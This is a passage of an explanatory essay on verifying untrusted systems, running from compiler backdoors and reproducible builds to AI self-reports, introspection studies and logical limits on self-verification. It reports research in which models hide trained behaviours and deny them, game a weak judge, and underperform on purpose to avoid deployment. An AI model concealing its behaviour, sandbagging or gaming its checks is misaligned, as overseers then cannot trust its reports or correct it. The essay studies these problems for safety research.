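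Other collections of software are much further behind. *No Snake Oil*, by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, which appears in the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026), studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public source of packages for Python, the language most people use to program with AI models. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote daleq4py, a program that ignores differences it can classify as harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. This makes many more packages checkable, but unlike a bit-for-bit comparison, it relies on rules about what counts as harmless, and a mistake in those rules could let a harmful change through.

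Rebuilding also becomes harder with time. In another study covered by Reproducible Builds, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from the F-Droid collection, all of which F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. Of these, 83% built successfully, and 94% of those builds were identical to the original, or about 78% overall. Most of the failures happened because other software that the build needed was no longer available. Anyone who wants to repeat a build years later has to keep everything that went into it, not just the source.

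Independent rebuilders would not have caught Thompson's backdoor. To reproduce a Debian package, a rebuilder has to recreate the original environment, including the compiler. If Debian's C compiler carried a backdoor that copied itself, every rebuilder would install that compiler and produce the same corrupted file. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more rebuilders would not fix it. Rebuilding catches tampering that reached one build machine but not the others, while DDC catches corruption in the compiler they share. DDC also depends on reproducible builds, because a tester can't apply it to a compiler whose untampered builds differ each time.

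Some developers want to avoid the rebuild altogether. Kettle, a system that Arko and Asad published in May 2026, runs the build inside a protected area of a processor, which signs a record of the source, the tools and the output. According to Reproducible Builds, the signature ultimately depends on the processor's manufacturer, so users no longer have to trust whoever operates the build machine. However, they have to trust the hardware more than before. The signed record would also list a corrupted compiler among the tools without showing that it was corrupted.

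### Starting from 357 bytes

DDC and independent rebuilds both start with an existing compiler executable, whose exact history may be unknown. *Bootstrapping* from a small seed removes the need for one. The builder starts with a program short enough for a person to check every byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable program from source, and repeats the process until they have a modern compiler.

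In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, an operating system that builds its packages from source, announced that they had traced its compilers back to a 357-byte seed from a project called stage0. The seed only reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the bytes they stand for. In hexadecimal, it fills about ten lines of text, which a patient reader can check against the processor's manual. Guix uses the seed to build a better version of the same tool, then an assembler, then a compiler for a small part of the C language. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which contains a larger C compiler. Mes builds tcc, tcc builds an early version of GCC, and early versions of GCC build later ones.

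A backdoor like Thompson's would be too large to hide in the seed that starts this chain. In the compilers that Cox ran, it took up 2,194 bytes, about six times the size of the whole seed. Each later program in the chain is clean if its source and the program before it are clean, and no stage depends on an executable that nobody can inspect.

Bootstrapping solves the problem of a compiler with unknown ancestors, but like DDC, it still requires people to trust the source and the hardware. They have to trust the source at every stage, including that of several old versions of GCC, which no individual could read in full. The seed also needs an operating system kernel and a processor to run it, and either could interfere. Nor does bootstrapping show that the executables people already have are clean, unless they compare these with the newly built ones. Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain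 Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026), which Wheeler lists as related work, starts instead from the shell, the standard command interpreter on Unix-like systems. Programmers have written several versions of the shell, so a builder could repeat the process with more than one.

Before the chain started from just 357 bytes, builders had to start with an executable of Mes or something larger, and they needed some assurance that it was clean. To get it, the developers used DDC, compiling Mes on GNU Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc as well. The resulting Mes compiler was identical every time. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of DDC on a real executable apart from his own, which suggests that few people have used the method since he published it.

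He also thinks the agreement increased confidence only to a limited extent. All three systems ran the Linux kernel and used the same standard C library, though in different versions, and all three compilers were GCC. A backdoor old enough to be in all those versions could have produced the same agreement.

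## When is a system's report about itself evidence?

Thompson's corrupted compiler passes the regeneration check just as an uncorrupted one does. A language model can also answer questions about itself, and asking takes far less work than finding a second compiler or repeating a build. The answer is evidence of the model's integrity only to the extent that a corrupted version would be less likely than an intact one to give it.

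### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 5% of systems of some kind are corrupted, and that each system checks itself and either passes or reports a fault. Probability theory gives the effect of a pass:

odds of corruption after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | corrupted) / *P*(pass | clean)

Here *P*(pass | corrupted) is the share of corrupted systems that pass, and *P*(pass | clean) is the share of clean systems that pass. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is one, a pass doesn't change the probability that the system is corrupted. The closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence that a system that passes is clean.

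Among 10,000 such systems, 500 are corrupted and 9,500 are clean. If 99% of the clean systems pass, 9,405 of them do. How strongly a pass indicates that a system is clean depends on how many corrupted systems also pass.

| Share of corrupted systems that pass | Corrupted systems that pass | Clean systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 495 | 9,405 | 5% |
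| 70% | 350 | 9,405 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 100 | 9,405 | 1.1% |

We would expect a corrupted system to pass its own check 99% of the time if the corruption doesn't disturb the check, as with Thompson's compiler. If some corruptions disrupt the self-report, the pass rate might be 70%. Lowering it to 20% will usually require an outside test.

A reported fault is much stronger evidence than a pass. If 70% of the 500 corrupted systems pass, the other 150 report a fault, and so do 95 clean systems by mistake. Of the 245 systems that report a fault, about 61% are therefore corrupted. A reported fault raises the chance of corruption from 5% to 61%, while a pass lowers it only to 3.6%. This difference depends on clean systems rarely reporting faults. If 10% of them did, a reported fault would raise the chance only to about 14%.

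The same weights produce all ten answers, so ten passes in a row aren't independent, and we can't assume they bring the chance down to about 0.2%, as independent passes would.

Researchers can't determine the likelihood ratio of a system's answer from the answer alone, but they can estimate it by questioning systems they know to be corrupted, usually because they planted the corruption themselves. The estimate applies to an unknown corruption only if that corruption is about as easy to notice as the planted ones.

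### The fuel gauge and the jester

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of one and is not evidence of honesty.

An argument from a track record can be circular, though it seems better than a bare assurance. Someone could list many beliefs they formed by sight, find that nearly all were true, and conclude that their eyesight is reliable, but they would have to check the list by looking. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) studied this kind of circle, in which the conclusion isn't one of the premises but nobody can defend the premises without it. He described his results as mostly optimistic, and in later work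 he argued that such an argument can justify its conclusion if the source is reliable. But he admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same argument, so it doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows how a track record can mislead. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time she reads it, she believes it and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many readings, she concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable, but a broken gauge would have given her the same record. Vogel calls this reasoning *bootstrapping*. A model that grades its own past answers using only its own judgement is doing the same thing.

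In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum suggests that an inquiry can't support a claim if it couldn't have undermined it. He imagines a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell the court about his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. Giacomo's stories are all true, but the king has learned nothing, because he would have heard convincing stories either way. Similarly, if a developer rewards a model for describing itself as honest regardless of how it behaves, the model's later claim to be honest is not evidence that it is.

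The worked example follows the same rule. About 97.5% of the systems pass, which lowers their chance of corruption to 3.6%, and the other 2.5% report corruption, which raises theirs to 61%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these chances average to the original 5%. If no system ever reported corruption, a pass would leave the chance at 5%.

Basic self-trust has a serious defence. If people had to show that a source was reliable before relying on it, they would need a second source to show this, then a third to support the second, and would end up knowing nothing. James Van Cleve, whom Titelbaum cites, argues that any theory strict enough to exclude bootstrapping is open to this kind of scepticism. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, adds that we over-intellectualise knowledge if we say that a reliable source cannot provide any until we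 know it is reliable.

This is a good reason to trust one's own eyes, which even someone comparing two hashes has to do. It is a weaker reason to trust a fuel gauge, because Roxanne could check the tank with a dipstick. The operator of an AI system usually has an independent way to check it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a view on which a circular argument cannot restore trust in a source that one already has reason to doubt. If 5% of similar systems are corrupted, the operator has reason to doubt the system's report.

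### Faults that a system would help to repair

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has made the best case for letting a system help to check itself. His argument concerns *corrigible* systems, which let people correct them and help with the correction. Christiano argues that even a roughly corrigible system would help its developers find and repair its remaining faults. The repairs would make it more corrigible, so it would help more with the next ones. He calls the range of starting points from which this works a basin of attraction. Developers would only have to build a system that starts within the basin, not a perfect one.

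In terms of the likelihood ratio, Christiano's argument implies that few corrupted systems will pass, because most will report their faults. This is plausible for faults that leave a system able and willing to report them. A cooperative coding agent that keeps misreading dates, for example, would probably report the problem if asked to check.

The argument assumes that the system is already roughly corrigible, which is the point in dispute. A system that is reluctant to report its faults lies outside the basin, and it may well claim to be inside. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, makes a similar point about using AI for safety research. AI systems powerful enough to help much would also be powerful enough to disempower humanity, so they would need to be substantially aligned before people could use them safely. The boundary of the basin is unknown. Alignment researchers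 told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own, and no agreement on what would count as enough.

Christiano could still be right about systems that are already roughly corrigible. If outside tests established that a system was roughly corrigible, its own reports could help find the many smaller faults that those tests missed. The reports would lose their value if a later modification damaged the system's corrigibility.

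### What models notice about their own training

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a fine-tuned model can sometimes describe the behaviour it has learned, even when the examples demonstrated that behaviour without describing it. They called this behavioural self-awareness. Nobody had trained these models to report on themselves, so the finding is a fair test of what an ordinary model can report about itself. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability as unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites research that found it much weaker for backdoors with narrow triggers.

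Broader changes are easier for a model to report. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on data known to make models behave harmfully in general, and then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did. The corruption changed the model's behaviour but left its self-report fairly accurate, so the likelihood ratio was clearly not one.

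An accurate report about one behaviour may reveal little about others. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, produced self-awareness by training a very small *adapter*, a set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that models represent this self-awareness separately for each type of task.

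The least encouraging results come from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The researchers measured how twelve model versions from six laboratories behaved in nine sets of tests, and asked each model to predict its own results. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many academic subjects. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where zero means no relationship and one a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the model the exact test questions. But answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour just as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35).

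The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. The models' predictions of their own harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general.

If a model answers from general ideas about AI assistants, its answer will be much the same before and after a corruption. Blandfort and Pawar compared ordinary models across situations and didn't look for planted faults, so their results don't contradict those of Vaugrante and colleagues. A model may correctly report that training has made it broadly harmful and still be unable to report reliably when it gives in to pressure. Many of the corruptions that matter for integrity are closer to giving in to pressure than to broad harmfulness.

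### Injected thoughts

A self-report could be accurate by luck, or because the model has read descriptions of similar models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether reports depend on what is happening inside the model by changing its activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. For example, he recorded a model's activations while it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

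A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before mentioning the concept and named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of Anthropic's production models reported noticing a thought in 100 trials. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so false alarms are rare but may still occur. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

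That last control is important because a smaller model failed a similar one. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), researchers injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B. The model then leaned further towards "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but it leaned just as far towards "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

Even a model that notices an injection may misidentify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models, which often detected that something was wrong but guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". If such a model reported a problem, that would be a reason to investigate, but its explanation would be a poor guide to where to look.

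The explanation also helped the models a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A real corruption would come without an explanation. It would also usually be in the weights, as part of how the model always works, whereas an injected concept briefly disturbs a model that otherwise works normally.

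Training strongly affects whether a model reports an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines Gemma3-27B, an open model. Before the later stages of its training, it claimed to notice a thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. The researchers also tested another open model, OLMo, at several stages of training. It began to distinguish the two cases only after *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When they repeated this training with the better and worse answers swapped, the model claimed to notice thoughts more often when there were none.

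The finished version of Gemma has internal features that produce "no" by default, and a strong enough sign of an injection suppresses them. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. If 5% of systems had a corruption as noticeable as these injections, a "no" would lower the chance of corruption to about 4.5% if it came from the ordinary version and to 2% if it came from the altered version. A "yes" from the altered version would raise the chance to about 32%.

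*Latent Introspection* provides another sign that models hold information they don't report. The model denied that anyone had injected a concept, but measurements of its inner layers showed that it had detected one. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity to injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

These results show that a model's denial can result from training rather than ignorance. The model's ability to report on itself comes from the same training process that shapes everything else it does, so corrupting that process could weaken the ability or make the model report the opposite of what is true.

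### Training a model not to confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a model can be trained not to report behaviour it still has. The researchers trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or holding a secret political loyalty. The copies often confessed when asked. The researchers then collected confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove anything revealing, and trained the copies on the rewritten answers. The 56 resulting models rarely confess, but all of them still show their hidden behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

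An outsider can sometimes get a model to describe its own hidden behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues trained a single adapter on several hundred models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, which were new to it, and 50 of them gave a correct description at least once. An automated investigator with access to the adapter and ten guesses per model found the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

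Corruption in the model under examination cannot alter this adapter, because the researchers keep it separate. But most of the computation that produces the report still uses that model's own weights. The adapter also did worse with behaviour that predated it. Between 22% and 26% of answers described a behaviour the researchers added after training the adapter, compared with only 8% to 10% when the model had the behaviour from the start. Corruption in a self-modifying system may also predate the tools its makers build to look for it.

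False alarms are a bigger problem, because the adapter tends to attribute behaviours from its training to models that don't have them. In one experiment, two models deliberately underperformed on tests, and 33% of their answers described something like this. But so did 15.8% of the answers from models that didn't deliberately underperform. If the prior chance of corruption were 5%, one such answer would raise it only to about 10%.

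Kutsyk and Zieliński tried the adapter on eight models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. For a model that slipped French phrases into its answers when a prompt contained some French, every prompt produced at least one correct answer out of five. For a model that switched to French on seeing a secret code, no answer was correct, and at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behaviour. They therefore developed a method that trains a new adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. This raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% of prompts and reduced the share of answers that described a false behaviour from 59% to 29%.

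They also tested the new method at several points while a model was learning to switch to French. Reports of the behaviour appeared for at most 8% of prompts before the model had largely learned it, and for more than 50% afterwards. The reports therefore reflected what the model had learned, not just what its training data contained. However, the method needs that training data, which a self-modifying system may have written itself.

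### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and assesses whether the answer followed them. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting what it did.

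In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

In one experiment, a judge that was bad at counting scored a model on writing sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge often accepted this. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, and by the end the model confessed nearly every time it had failed.

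Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the effort involved. A model may be unable to follow a difficult instruction, so it can get more reward by cheating. Showing how it cheated is easy, and so is confirming it for the judge. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, a true confession still gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time.

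This is good evidence that self-reports can stay accurate under the same pressure that makes the work dishonest. But the judge was only weak, whereas a corrupted judge could reward denials, and AuditBench shows that models readily learn to deny things. A system that trains its own successor might well supply the judge.

The confessions also depend on the model recognising that it did something wrong. OpenAI found that most missing confessions came from confusion, not concealment. A corruption that changed what the model regards as a violation could therefore leave its confessions sincere but wrong. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the problems people ask about and never mention others. In their follow-up tests, training improved confessions in most areas but apparently made them worse when the model had deliberately underperformed. It often admitted giving wrong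 answers but not its reason, which was to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment.

Agents can also learn to report themselves while they work. Lee, Chen and Korbak (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. The share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. The researchers controlled this training too, so the result applies to agents whose reporting habit nobody had tampered with.

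After a system modifies itself, the reports it was trained to give may no longer be accurate. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) gives some evidence that they can stay accurate. Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to state how its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. The correct statements were based on the model's behaviour before training. A penalty discouraged that behaviour from changing, but it still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had learned only from examples of the old. In similar tests, the figure was 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

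The explanations continued to match the model as it changed only while the training examples stayed reasonably close to its current behaviour. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations described the old model better than the new one.

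## What do logic, computability and information theory rule out?

An AI system that could prove its own reasoning sound might not need an outside comparison, because unlike a self-report, a proof can be checked step by step without trusting whoever wrote it. But the AI would have to write the proof in some system of axioms and rules, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system (one free of contradictions) that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency.

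### A theory that proves its own consistency

In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. Most mathematics fits inside a theory called ZFC. A theory is *inconsistent* if it proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1. For a theory *T*, the notation *T* ⊢ φ means that *T* proves the statement φ. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, which logicians can code as numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can contain statements about its own proofs. Let □φ be the statement that *T* proves φ. The statement that *T* is consistent, Con(*T*), is then ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not".

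Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory *T* that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

if *T* is consistent, then *T* does not prove Con(*T*).

If *T* is inconsistent, it does prove Con(*T*), because every statement follows from a contradiction. Even if a system could produce such a proof, the proof would therefore give no reassurance. A theory passes this check only if it is inconsistent, whereas Thompson's compiler passes its check whether or not it is corrupted.

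The theorem still allows a consistent theory to prove many facts about itself. For example, a program that reasons in *T* can prove that its own code contains a certain instruction or stops within a thousand steps.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

if *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ.

The formula in brackets means "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts *T* will accept this for every φ, but *T* proves it only for those φ that *T* also proves.

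Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), and add ¬φ to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, meaning that *T* doesn't prove φ. The enlarged theory also proves that if *T* doesn't prove φ, then adding ¬φ to *T* causes no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

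### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed that Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that builds its own successor. Suppose an agent takes an action *b* only after finding a proof in *T* that *b* is safe, and that its successor will follow the same rule. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof in *T* that whatever the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has three steps:

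1. The successor takes *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe. The parent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

Step 2 has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves it for a particular *b* only if *T* already proves that *b* is safe. The parent would have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, which leaves little reason to build a successor that can reason for itself. This violates what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle. As *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states it, an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do.

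The parent can complete the argument if it reasons in a stronger theory than its successor. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₆. But *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Each generation reasons in a weaker theory than the one before, and the generation that reaches *T*₀ can't use the argument to approve a successor.

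The obstacle makes an agent too strict, so it rejects successors that are in fact safe. The obstacle applies only when the parent wants to approve the successor's future actions all at once. A parent that stays in charge and checks the proof for each action as it comes up doesn't need step 2.

### What the ways round it give up

The simplest remedy, adding an axiom that the agent's own theory proves only true statements, fails because the theory would then prove everything, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares model an agent with a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. With the new axiom, the agent could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so it could justify any suggestion.

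The problem with excessive self-trust can also be shown without formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point. It can press the button now or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that waiting is still fine. Either way, the button eventually gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. Any way around the obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

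Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is reliable, so an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The guarantee covers only claims that a property holds at every time step, and a program must be able to check the property at each step. "Up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" is one such property. The guarantee doesn't cover a promise to press a button eventually.

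Other researchers replaced proof with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that can describe its own probabilities to any desired precision, though not exactly. This avoids a direct contradiction, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't automatically help either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

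In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising them. If these probabilities are used as betting prices, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its later judgements, in the sense that its current probability for a statement, given that it will later assign that statement a probability above *p*, is at least about *p*. The algorithm also assigns a probability approaching 1 to the claim that its underlying theory contains no contradiction among proofs up to any length it can compute, although its probability that the theory contains no contradiction at all does not approach 1.

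These results avoid Gödel's and Löb's theorems because they don't require certainty. They hold in the limit as the algorithm keeps running, and don't show how long it must run before the trust is justified. They also concern the same algorithm at a later time, not a successor with different code. Most importantly, they apply to an algorithm that works as designed. A corrupted algorithm could be just as confident in its future judgements even if the theorem doesn't hold for it.

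Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever action they expect to have the best results. Under certain assumptions, they prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent's rewards depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. Another is that its separate decisions fit together well, which they admit amounts to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as sketches. Even a finished theorem of this kind would show only that an intact agent has no motive to remove its safeguards, which a fault or an attacker could still remove.

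The existing solutions deal with both the obstacle and the paradox, but *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes them as "by no means satisfactory". The subject is also some distance from current AI, since language models don't choose their successors by proving theorems. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, says that this kind of logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. The obstacle would matter for a system that used formal proof to justify changes to its own code, and a developer who wanted very high confidence in those changes would be likely to use formal proof there.

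### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. These axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its makers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. When it finds both, the machine switches. Continuing unchanged includes any rewrites the searcher might find later, so switching now has to be better than waiting for a better rewrite.

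The replacement can even remove the proof searcher, provided the old searcher has proved this worthwhile. The machine therefore has no permanently protected part, only a rule about how each change must begin. However, it has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Fallenstein and Soares add that such proofs may be very hard to find, because the machine must compare a rewrite with its own future behaviour, which depends on what it will later prove. That comparison runs into the Löbian obstacle. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* drops the proofs and keeps changes that improve test results.

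A Gödel machine's proofs also assume the machine's integrity, because they rely on axioms that describe the original code running on working hardware. If a fault damaged the routine that checks proofs, the axioms would still describe the undamaged routine. The machine could then accept a rewrite based on an invalid proof, and its axioms would not reveal the error.

### Rice's theorem

An outside verifier that examines the system's code avoids this circularity, but it faces a limit that Henry Rice proved in 1953. No algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behavior has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

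The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose somebody had a perfect test for whether a program ever leaks a password. Given any program *M*, they could write a new program that runs *M* with no connection to the outside world and leaks the password once *M* stops. The new program leaks the password if and only if *M* stops, so the test would also solve Turing's problem and therefore can't exist. Moser and colleagues' result about tests for self-improvement is the same kind of limit.

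Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to programs that modify themselves. He represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). He proves that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether *x* and Φ(*x*) are either both safe or both unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same safety status is a property of what a program does.

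He then concludes that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ makes it answer only the input 0. No modified program is safe, so when the original is known to be safe, an algorithm can decide the question by always answering no. The undecidability in his theorem comes from not knowing whether the original program was safe.

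His conclusion still holds for some kinds of self-modification. For example, a harmless program could carry a second, arbitrary program as unused data, and a modification could discard the first and start the second. The current version is always safe, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will be. The question is easy for other modifications. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if the makers allow only a small, fixed set of changes.

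### Supervisors above supervisors

If no fixed algorithm can verify every AI system, a second AI system might supervise the first, and a third might supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this *regress* never ends. He says a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss something, while an equally capable one will need supervision itself, so the last supervisor is always unverified.

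His proof relies heavily on the assumption that every supervisor also modifies itself. He argues that an adequate supervisor must be able to run any computation, but an ordinary laptop can do that without rewriting its own software. The makers could freeze a supervisor and check its weights against a stored hash. That would stop the regress for later corruption, but they would still need evidence that the supervisor worked well when they froze it.

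The claim that weaker supervisors must miss something has a narrower basis than it seems, because Gumbau Mezquita considers a verifier that sees only a program's behaviour on a finite number of inputs. If the tests cover inputs 0 to *t*, a program can behave well on all of them and badly from *t* + 1 onwards. If the verifier adds a test in every round, each new version can move its bad behaviour one input further on, so that it passes every round while remaining unsafe.

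A verifier that reads the code doesn't have this limitation. Suppose a purchasing agent's payments all go through one line of code that reduces any amount above £100 to £100. A short proof about that line covers infinitely many inputs, and the verifier can check the proof without being as capable as the rest of the agent.

Rice's theorem likewise doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. The leaking program in the proof is hard to judge because it contains an arbitrary program *M*, and makers who want a verifiable system can avoid writing it that way. Gabriel Melo and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025, which Gumbau Mezquita describes as restricting AI systems to finite machines that are guaranteed to stop. A verifier could in principle check such machines exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware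 configurations. But he accepts that an algorithm can do it for any one fixed configuration, and makers need to certify only the systems they build.

His objection about the amount of computation required is more serious. A machine with 54 gigabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 432 billion possible states, so nobody could check them one by one. Verification is practical only if the program's structure allows a short proof. Nobody has found such a structure in a language model's weights for a property like honesty, and nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to prove that a model has it.

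### Information in a closed loop

Some self-improving systems produce their own training data as well as their own code. The *data-processing inequality* limits what such a system can know about the world outside it. The inequality uses *mutual information*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures in bits how much *Y* reveals about *X* on average. Suppose that *Y* depends on *X*, and that *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, as when somebody copies a copy. Then

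*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Processing can make data easier to use, but as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts it, it can't "create information out of thin air".

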